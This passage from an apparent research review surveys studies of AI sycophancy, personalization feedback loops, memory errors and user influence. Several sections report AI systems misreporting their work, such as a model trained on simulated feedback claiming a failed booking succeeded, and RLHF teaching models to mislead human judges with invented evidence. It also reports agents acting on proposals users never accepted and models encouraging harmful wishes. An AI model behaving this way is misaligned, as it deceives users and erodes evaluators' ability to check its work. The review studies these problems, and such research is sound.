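| Social sycophancy (*ELEPHANT*) | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

In all nine combinations of model and test, the model's sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that most sycophancy comes from pretraining and SFT.

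Inside each model, a pattern associated with sycophancy was activated about as strongly, on average, by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples as by preference examples. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. Preferred answers activated the pattern more strongly than rejected ones, so preference training may still have pushed the models toward sycophancy.

The 92% figure understates the effect of the later stages. In the opinion test, a model that ignores the user would still agree about half the time. For Tülu 3, agreement rose from 84.8% to 92.0% during preference training, so SFT accounts for 92% of the final score but only 83% of the part above chance. The *ELEPHANT* scores also count warmth, and SFT teaches a base model to speak like a considerate assistant, so some of the jump from 47% to 78% may be politeness.

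Approval could also have influenced these models through SFT. Developers generated much of the SFT data with frontier models that had been through preference training. The new models may therefore have learned an earlier assistant's tendency to agree by imitating its responses, as OpenAI believes happened with the goblins. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues argue that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 versions of open models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the prompt included someone's claim that a wrong option was correct. In the other, the user objected after the model answered.

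Claims in the prompt already influenced every base model, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable stranger's. Later training mostly preserved such rankings of speakers. But some of this influence was unrelated to the speaker's credibility. Simply mentioning that "B" was one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

Counting changed answers can hide how much a user's claim influences a model. Suppose a base model favours the correct option by 1 unit of log-odds and a user's claim reduces that by 1.5, so the answer changes. After training, the model might favour the correct option by 5 units and the same claim might reduce that by 3. The model now keeps its answer, although the claim moved it twice as far. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made models favour their answers much more strongly, whether those answers were right or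 wrong.

The tendency to give in to a user's objection mostly appeared after pretraining. When a user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models usually kept their correct answers. Most of the released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. The tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

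The base models that Yang and colleagues tested, by contrast, often gave in when challenged. The researchers' challenges escalated to arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues' simplest objection included no reason. Such differences make studies of sycophancy hard to compare. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways of measuring sycophancy, none of which involved asking people whether they found the answers sycophantic.

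### Preference training without anyone's approval

Preference training can make a model much more sycophantic even when human preferences aren't the cause. Blank, Ying and colleagues asked OLMo 3 questions it could answer correctly and then challenged its answers (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after preference training with DPO.

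Most of the increase came from the half of the training data that automatically ranks answers from Qwen3-32B above those from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. None of the examples showed a model giving in to a user's objection.

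The habit of giving in to objections seems to have come from the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's answers counted as better, OLMo 3's rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

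Filtering didn't help because the habit didn't come from any small group of examples. The researchers estimated that even removing 70% of the dataset would leave the effect intact. Ordinary SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase, so the contrast between the two models' answers mattered, even though no person had expressed a preference between them.

The stage at which sycophancy appears is weak evidence of whether user approval caused it. Human approval can influence a model during supervised fine-tuning, through training text written by an earlier assistant, and preference training can add sycophancy that no user asked for. To isolate the effect of approval, a developer would need to train copies of the same model on the same prompts and answers, changing only whose judgements determine which answers are preferred.

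### Automated judges and user profiles

Using AI judges instead of people doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

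They used these instructions to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and trained matching versions of it with instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for their opposites, a difference of 2.95 points. A model trained with neutral instructions did so in 37.9%. The difference was 0.34 points after ten steps and was still growing when training ended.

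The researchers deliberately chose values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant instructions can teach a model to agree, but doesn't show how often this happens in commercial training.

The last part of the study examined personalization, which can increase agreement without further training. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement with particular fictional users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. It rose in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

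| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversations without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical conversation only | −1.45 |

Giving the models a different user's profile had little effect on agreement, but giving them a long conversation with a different user still increased it. Personal conversation may therefore encourage agreement even when it reveals nothing about the current user. The users were fictional, with detailed profiles and messages written to match, so the results measure how sensitive the models are to this context, not how often the effect occurs with real users. The results are consistent with OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's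 sycophancy worse.

The study's three sets of numbers can't be used to rank causes. The gaps of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points describe which answers people preferred, while the 2.95 and 6.97 points are changes in models' behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the human preferences, so training on even a small preference gap could still change behaviour more than a user profile does.

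### What happens over several releases

There is very little direct evidence that user approval makes assistants more sycophantic from one release to the next. OpenAI's account covers a single update, which the company withdrew after a few days, and doesn't establish that reactions to that model were used to train a later one. Most of the other studies examine fixed datasets or a single course of training.

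The preference data suggest that the effect of training on user approval could depend heavily on which users give it. If every answer either agreed with the user or didn't, a model that imitated the preferred answers would change the average agreement rate by half the gap between preferred and rejected answers. On invalid moral claims, one round of this training would raise agreement by about 12 points using the choices of Chatbot Arena's voters, and lower it by about 1 point using those of Community Alignment's annotators. The effect of later rounds would depend on how the new answers changed people's choices, which a fixed dataset can't be used to predict.

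Cheng and colleagues' participants said they wanted to return to the sycophantic chatbot, so such an assistant might also collect more feedback from the people who like it. But they said this right after a short experiment, which doesn't show whether they would have kept using the chatbot, or kept approving of its answers after acting on its advice.

A direct test would follow several consecutive releases, trained with and without a reward for user approval, and give each one the same questions in which the user is wrong. It would also need to keep the other training data the same, because Blank and colleagues' results show that changing the models that write the answers can alter sycophancy by itself.

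Deployment can also expose sycophancy. The GPT-4o update did well with a small group of users before launch, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the full release, partly because of user feedback. People at the company had to interpret that feedback, whereas a system that simply trained on thumbs-up clicks might have kept the flattery.

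## Personalization and choices the system has shaped

Users can only react to the answers an assistant gives them. An assistant that learns a user's taste from those reactions learns nothing about the kinds of answer it never gives, so an early mistake about the user's taste can last indefinitely, even if that taste never changes.

Suppose a user likes 60% of detailed answers and 50% of brief ones. The assistant tries each style once, and from then on uses whichever has the better average so far. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that the user likes only the brief answer. The average for detailed answers is then zero, and the average for brief answers always stays above zero, so the assistant never gives this user a detailed answer again.

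If both first answers fail and the assistant breaks ties at random, it settles on whichever style succeeds first, which is the brief one 45% of the time. This adds another 9 percentage points, so at least 29% of users with this taste get stuck with the style they like less.

More data from brief answers doesn't fix this. After 1,000 of them, the assistant has an accurate estimate for brief answers but still only one observation of a detailed one. Cursor Tab has the same problem if it wrongly stops making suggestions in some kind of file. Users of a chat assistant can ask for more detail, but someone whose only detailed answer was a bad one may not think to.

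### Recommender systems trained on their own recommendations

Recommender systems choose which films, songs or products to show each person, and their developers usually retrain them on what people pick. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied the consequences in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. "Algorithmic confounding" means that the data mix people's tastes with the effects of earlier recommendations.

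The simulation had 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items appeared in each of 100 rounds, and every user picked one item based on its appeal and its position in the recommender's list. An item in tenth place had to look about six times as appealing as the item in first place to be picked over it. The simulation compared six recommenders. Four used ordinary methods: overall popularity, item attributes, friends' choices, and matrix factorization, which infers hidden dimensions of taste from who picked what. A fifth recommended items at random, and a sixth, called "ideal", had access to every user's true tastes.

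To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each user with the most similar user, according to the recommender. They divided the number of items both had picked by the number that at least one had picked. Two people with ten items each and four in common would score 4/16, or 0.25. The researchers then subtracted the same pair's score under the ideal recommender, so a positive result meant the two had become more alike than their tastes justified.

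A recommender trained only once, after 50 rounds of random recommendations, temporarily made users slightly more alike than an ideal recommender did. When retraining took place every round after the first ten, all four ordinary recommenders made users more alike than the ideal one did. This excess kept growing, without a matching increase in how much users liked their picks. The users who lost the most compared with the ideal recommender also tended to become the most like their nearest neighbour. Personalization can therefore make people's choices more uniform, and people with unusual tastes may lose the most from it.

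The comparison is imperfect because the retrained recommenders started with less random data and influenced users for longer. *T-RECS* (2021) rebuilt the simulation from the published description and ran 400 trials of each recommender. Repeated training again made users much more alike, but the replication used the same two schedules, so it has the same limitation.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) uses a different model, in which users' interests change. Interest in an item rises after a click and falls when the user ignores it. The paper uses "filter bubble" for a system's narrow selection of what to show, and "echo chamber" for the way repeated exposure strengthens or weakens an interest. It proves that, under mild conditions, interest in an item eventually becomes extreme if the system never stops showing it.

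In Jiang and colleagues' main simulation, five recommenders each showed a user five items at a time from a set of 100, for 5,000 steps. All but the random one soon concentrated on five items. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly pushed those interests to extremes faster than two that had to learn them by trial and error. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, perfect knowledge of users' tastes solved the problem. Better prediction therefore helps when taste is fixed but can make the problem worse when taste responds to the system. The best remedies Jiang and colleagues found were continual random exploration and a steadily growing supply of new items.

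Jiang and colleagues review evidence from real platforms and note that it is less consistent. Nguyen and colleagues (2014) found that both the recommendations on the film site MovieLens and the films users watched became less diverse over time. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) found that people's own choices did more than Facebook's algorithm to create echo chambers. Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) linked online services to greater political polarization but also to more exposure to opposing views. Several studies of online news found evidence against filter bubbles. The simulations show that the mechanism can work, but not how strong it is on any real platform.

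### Why personalize at all

A developer could avoid individual lock-in by pooling everyone's preferences, but this imposes the majority's taste on everyone else, as Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats, training on the pooled data favours directness, and the model suits the 40% badly. The raters are also mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, so what most of them prefer may not be what most users prefer.

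The disadvantage adds up over several qualities. If people split 60/40 on each of directness, formality and length, and these preferences are independent, only 22% are in the majority on all three.

Gârbacea argues that personalization would help people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. This holds only if the system learns each person's taste correctly, and it has far less data on one person than on everyone. Suppose 1,000 users all have the taste in the opening example. A system that pooled their reactions would almost certainly learn that detailed answers are better, but one that learned about each user separately would leave at least 290 of them with brief answers.

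The balance changes when users' tastes differ. If 60% of users have that taste and 40% have the reverse, giving everyone detailed answers succeeds 56% of the time. Knowing each user's taste perfectly would raise this to 60%, but the rule of trying each style once achieves at most 57%. Most of the possible benefit therefore depends on learning each user's taste well. Gârbacea describes one approach that divides the reward model into a shared part and a user-specific part, so it doesn't have to rely only on a new user's few reactions.

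Critics object that personalized systems could manipulate people more effectively, trap them in filter bubbles or lock in their current values. Gârbacea acknowledges these risks but replies that a model trained on pooled preferences also imposes particular norms. She proposes "bounded personalization", in which tone, length and technical level could vary freely, value-laden topics would need safeguards and user control, and factual accuracy and safety would stay the same for everyone.

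### Three ways to store a preference

| Method | What it stores | What updates it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes about the user | Software that summarizes conversations | Edit or delete the note |
| User vector | A list of numbers | A score based on the user's reactions | Reset the numbers |
| Separate training | Additional model weights | Training on one user's or organization's data | Discard or retrain the weights |

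Notes are the easiest to inspect, but they can fail to show how little evidence supports them. *HabitusMem* (2026) points out that memory systems store an incidental observation in the same form as a habit confirmed many times. In the opening example, the software might write "prefers brief answers" after one success, and the assistant couldn't later distinguish this from a preference the user had stated repeatedly.

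A user vector helps a system decide which notes to use. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) describe one such design in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*. A small model turns conversations into notes, such as an instruction to show every step when solving algebra. The system represents each note as a vector of 256 numbers and ranks the notes for each request:

score = relevance to the request + user vector · note vector

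The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, so a note scores higher if its vector points in the same direction as the user's. The top three notes go into the prompt, along with preferences that apply to every task.

The user's next message then supplies a reward, r, between −1 and 1. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" lower it, and words such as "thanks" or "continue" raise it. If the message changes the subject, the reward moves closer to zero. The system uses it to update the user vector:

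change in user vector = η × g × (r − b) × (average of the notes used − expected average)

The learning rate η is 0.01 for a long-term vector, which persists between sessions, and 0.05 for a short-term one, which fades during a session and resets at the end. The baseline b is a running average of the user's past rewards. The "expected average" covers all the candidate notes, weighted by their current scores. A reward above b moves the user vector towards the notes in the prompt, and a reward below b moves it away from them.

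The factor g estimates how far the choice of notes was responsible for the reaction:

| User's next message | Notes closely matched the request | Notes didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly negative | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Clearly positive | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If the notes were relevant and the user still complained, the system attributes the complaint mostly to the language model. Without this attribution factor, the vectors grew far too large and drifted in direction. But when the notes are relevant and the baseline is zero, praise moves the vector three times as far as an equally strong complaint. Someone who praises and complains equally often would therefore still push the vector towards the notes already in use. A note that never reaches the top three is never tested itself, like the detailed answers in the opening example, though users can always state a preference again.

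Hao and colleagues tested the system with 60 simulated users, who each had 60 sessions of maths or programming:

| System | Tasks solved | Sessions that ran out of turns |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% |
| Notes without user vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% |
| Notes with user vectors | 55.2% | 26.4% |

The vectors mainly made up for the harm from adding notes. The long-term vector's contribution is unclear because its average length was only 0.0033 after 60 sessions. If the note vectors have a length of about 1, a vector that short would change a note's score by less than 0.01.

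Separate training can change a model more deeply than notes in a prompt. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of small sets of additional weights from a single graphics processor, so training one set per user may be affordable. An organization could instead train one set for all its staff, but that would pool preferences again, on a smaller scale. If 60% of the staff liked direct answers, the other 40% would get them too.

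### What a profile does to advice

Bounded personalization requires an assistant to adapt its manner to a user without changing its judgement. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that assistants often fail to do this. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary requests, making 90 each on average.

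The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit. As in Cheng and colleagues' scenarios, readers had blamed the writer. Each model answered without context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile extracted from those conversations. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't say or imply that the user had done something wrong. The last two columns show the estimated change from the first column, in percentage points.

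| Model | Sycophantic without context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three models, a short profile had a larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize the answer, which came with the profile, mattered more than the information about the user. Unrelated synthetic conversations also raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the effect of context had nothing to do with the user. The results for GPT 5.1 suggest that developers can avoid the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found an average increase of 6.97 points from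 matching profiles, but this effect also differed greatly between models.

The students also rated two models' explanations of US policy issues. Giving a model a student's conversations brought its explanations closer to the student's views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only if the model could infer those views.

Jain and colleagues stopped after one answer, so they didn't observe a feedback loop. But the reasoning about the two styles in the opening example could also apply to taking the user's side and pointing out a mistake. If a profile makes an assistant point out fewer mistakes, the user has fewer chances to approve of a correction. The assistant may then infer that the user prefers agreement, even if the user would have valued the corrections more.

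### Errors that produce their own evidence

A wrong note can also create the records that later seem to confirm it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this *error reproduction*. An agent derives a faulty rule from past tasks, follows it, records what it did, and derives the same rule from the new record. Deleting the original rule leaves those records in place. Similarly, software with a note that a user prefers brief answers would fill the conversation history with brief answers, and could then write the same note again from that history.

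The researchers compared agents that stored the guidance they derived with agents that used it for one task and then discarded it. Both kept records of what had happened. The tasks were household chores in a text-based game and shopping on a simulated website:

| Model and task | Success when guidance was discarded | Success when guidance was stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
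| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Stored guidance clearly did harm here, but the comparison doesn't show that errors reproduced themselves. The only evidence Wang and colleagues report for that is associations between earlier and later rules. Discarding the guidance doesn't fully break the loop, because the records still contain actions the guidance influenced.

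Repeated rewriting can damage a model's memory even when the evidence is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 puzzles that it could solve without memory. The model updated its written lessons after every puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, its accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen to about 53%. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%. The researchers suggest that early mistakes influence later rewrites.

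More capable models can have the same problem. In another test, agents had full control over their own memories. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 78% without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 peaked at 58% with memory and fell to 48%, still above its 40% without memory.

Keeping the original evidence seems to limit the damage from errors in an agent's memory. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted such errors and found that 80% of the distorted values remained at the end of the dialogue. The errors raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other evidence was available, but by only 10 when other records or images still supported the right answer.

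These experiments used facts and tasks with correct answers. Mistakes about taste may be harder to detect, because a user who puts up with brief answers can look the same as one who prefers them. Corrections don't always last, either. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) quotes a user who said a companion agent understood a correction immediately, but "later it would forget again".

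### When agents act unprompted

A chat assistant shows the user every answer, but a personal agent can decline an invitation or send a message without the user knowing there was a choice. If the user doesn't react, they may have approved or may not have noticed. An agent that always asks first learns how often the user says yes, while one that acts without asking learns only about the mistakes the user notices.

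An agent can also mistake its own suggestions for the user's wishes. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches, and the user changes the subject without answering. If the assistant saves the offer to memory as a standing preference, it may decline the next pitch without asking.

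The test used 160 scenarios. For each proposal, an agent had to act if the user had accepted it and ask if the user had ignored it, and the agent scored only if it did both correctly. No agent succeeded in more than 23% of cases with any of the four memory systems tested. Giving agents the full history didn't solve the problem, so information missing from memory wasn't the only cause.

Better recall of the proposals could lead to more unauthorized action. Qwen3.8-Flash, using a memory system called Mem0, carried out 26% of the ignored proposals. Also giving it the text of the proposals raised this to 53%. In a comparison without Mem0's own notes, adding whether the user had accepted each proposal raised Qwen's success rate on the paired test from 9% to 34%. With Mem0 alone, Qwen failed 87% of the pairs but carried out only 26% of the ignored proposals, so most of its failures had other causes,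 such as asking again about something the user had already accepted.

Too many questions are also a burden, and people differ in how many they will tolerate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can learn this in *Why Bother Me Again?* Four simulated users each had 99 sessions with an agent over four simulated months. The users had preferences about things like when the agent should ask for confirmation or make contact first, and these often differed between work and private life. They never stated these preferences directly, so the agent had to infer them, mostly from the users' reactions to its behaviour.

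Agents with memory systems that searched for relevant past information did no better than agents without memory. A system that kept its notes in files chose the right behaviour more often, but it also applied preferences where they didn't belong, such as a work preference in private life. Even with the correct preference available, agents had difficulty overriding their default behaviour. A user could therefore object to the same unnecessary question several times and still get it again.

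## Feedback from users the assistant has influenced

A thumbs-up can reflect a mistaken belief that the assistant caused or a preference it helped create. Suppose an assistant's attempt to book a flight fails, but it tells the user that the flight is booked. The user gives a thumbs-up and only discovers the problem at the airport. Another user discusses politics for months with an assistant that leans one way and comes to share its views. That user's approval is sincere and may last, but the assistant has changed what the user approves of.

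The false confirmation could be an ordinary error, and the political lean could come from pretraining. But if developers train on the clicks, and false confirmations or persuasive conversations get more clicks than honest answers, training makes this behaviour more common by rewarding the assistant for influencing its users, even if nobody intended that.

A developer can correct the rating of the flight by checking whether a ticket exists, but no similar check would correct the political user's rating, because that user isn't mistaken about their own opinion. When training rewards influence, collecting more ratings can make the problem worse.

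### More convincing, but not more correct

An ordinary RLHF setup can teach a model to mislead the people who judge it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with answer keys. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

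For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train one for the programming task. A pilot study showed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34.

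Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten programming students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Mistaken judgements, before and after |
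|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% and 65.1% | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% and 70.2% | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% and 47.9% | 31.3% and 45.7% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. The third column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a different mix of questions.

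RLHF made the model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent and their invented evidence more believable. Before training, these arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. The model's programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on running their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

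The evaluators didn't put in less effort with the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The cause therefore seems to be the flaws in the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

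The experiment's design partly explains the programming result, since the reward never required passing more than two simple tests. But the reading task has no such shortcut, and the effect there was larger. It is less clear how well the result would hold for larger models or for people with more time.

The experiment also stopped after one round. If a developer had retrained the reward model on these judgements, about two-thirds of the wrong answers to the reading questions in the third column would have counted as correct, and the next round of training would have reinforced them.

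The researchers also tried to detect the problem with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than chance on the models trained with RLHF, although a similar one had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### How people's views move

An assistant can shift someone's opinion without openly arguing for anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. A suggestion appeared when a writer paused, and the writer could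 accept it word by word with the Tab key.

Another 500 people judged the opinions in the finished posts, and the writers answered a survey about their own views. Both the posts and the survey answers moved considerably towards the model's side. A developer who later trained a new model on such posts as evidence of what people think would partly be training it on the first model's slant.

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the model's slant strong. With a weaker instruction, the model tended to follow writers who clearly disagreed with the slant, so the researchers had the software repeat the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant might therefore strengthen users' existing opinions more often than it replaces them. The survey also took place in the same session, so it doesn't show whether the new views lasted.

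*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a bias from people to a model and then to other people. In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad. The researchers trained an image classifier on these judgements and showed its answers to new participants, always after they had given their own.

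| Who judged the faces | Share called "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53% |
| Classifier trained on their judgements | 65% |
| New people, before seeing the classifier's answers | 50% |
| The same new people, in their last block with the classifier | 61% |

The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's judgements were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced the 3-point bias. When they added the same bias to random labels, it classified every group as sad because the bias was the only pattern it could learn, as with the classifier that labelled every photograph "nurse".

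The new participants changed their answer about a third of the time when the classifier's answer differed from theirs. More importantly, their first answers also became more biased, even though they gave them before seeing the classifier's answers for those faces. This didn't happen when participants saw other people's answers instead. Their bias grew less when the researchers told them that the classifier was a person, so some of its influence came from the label "AI". An accurate AI system improved people's judgements.

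This is good evidence that one full pass through the feedback loop can amplify a bias, at least for quick, low-stakes judgements of blurry material. The researchers didn't train a second classifier on the drifted answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would keep growing. Political or moral opinions may also be harder to change than an impression of twelve faces.

### The lock-in hypothesis

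Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that if this feedback loop continued, people and language models could reinforce each other's beliefs until a whole population settled on false ones that new evidence could hardly change.

In their mathematical model, users each make noisy observations of some unknown quantity and report their beliefs to an assistant. The assistant combines the reports and announces the result. Each user treats this as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinion. They therefore count some evidence twice, and the assistant then learns from the inflated beliefs. The group locks in when

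number of users × assistant's trust in each user × users' trust in the assistant > 1

A trust of 1 means treating someone's stated belief as being as reliable as they say it is, and lower values discount it. With 100 users and a trust of 0.15 in both directions, each trip from the users to the assistant and back multiplies the weight of old opinions by 100 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25, so after ten trips it has grown more than 3,000-fold. Fresh observations accumulate only at a steady rate, so the old opinions come to outweigh them. With a trust of 0.05, the product is 0.25, so old opinions fade and the group approaches the truth.

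The theorem shows that a locked-in group won't settle on exactly the right value, but the error may be small. If the 100 users' errors are independent, averaging cancels most of them, and the group is off by about a tenth of one user's typical error, or less. A bias that everyone starts with is more dangerous because averaging doesn't remove it. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people check facts, that models learn from sources other than their users, and that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less.

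They then simulated 100 people discussing four disputed topics from Reddit with a trusted authority. After 200 rounds, opinions on every topic had converged near one extreme. This is unsurprising, because one small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both the people and the authority, and its instructions specified how much the people should trust the authority.

Their evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured the variety of those about morality, politics and religion. Over a year, this variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. However, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. The result for the last GPT-3.5 switch was inconsistent under other measures.

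The study also followed the most active 1% of users to check whether individuals had changed, rather than the mix of users. Variety fell on all six measures after the switches, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. New versions of a model differ in abilities and style as well as training data, so even a clear drop wouldn't show that the model had learned users' beliefs and repeated them back. People also ask chatbots about many things they don't believe. The study is weak evidence for lock-in, but it gives a reason to run a controlled experiment.

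### When influence raises the score

A system that predicts clicks can improve its score by changing its audience into one that is easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a training method will produce this behavior. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for a change that a system causes in its own data. The shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer collisions.

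In their terms, an incentive is *present* if influencing the data would improve the system's score. It is *hidden* if the training method wouldn't lead the system to act on it, even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would. For example, a news recommender might score better later by changing readers' interests. But if training rewards only the next click, this benefit may never affect what the recommender learns.

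They tested this with a simple game. In each round, a program can defect or cooperate. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in that round and raises it by one point in the next. A program that always cooperates therefore averages half a point more per round than one that always defects. But a training method that counts only the current round should produce a program that defects, and ordinary methods almost always did.

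Adding *population-based training* changed the result. This method trains several copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but copies that happened to cooperate scored well later, so selection kept them. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, which revealed the supposedly hidden incentive.

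Even without this selection, a common method called Q-learning produced mostly cooperative behaviour in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its last action, so the method credited the current cooperation with points that earlier cooperation had earned.

In a news service simulated by Krueger and colleagues, showing a topic increased readers' interest in it, and readers who disliked the top story came back less often. Population-based training improved the recommender's predictions faster, but it also changed the audience faster and shifted readers' interests further. The researchers tried moving copies of the recommender between separate environments so that no copy would benefit from its own influence. This worked in simple tests but not in the news service.

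These toy systems show that an assistant trained on single answers could still learn to shape its users, though they don't show that any assistant has. A developer who tests several versions of an assistant on users and releases the most popular one is running a slow form of the same selection. The developer may unknowingly choose a version because it has made its users easier to please.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up clicks

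Some forms of influence are rewarded immediately, so training can produce them without any such selection. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the latest model held conversations of one or two turns, and another language model rated them as a user might. The researchers then used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization to train on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

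There were four settings, with about 128,000 different opening prompts in total:

| Setting | What tended to please the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | Taking the step and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
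| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

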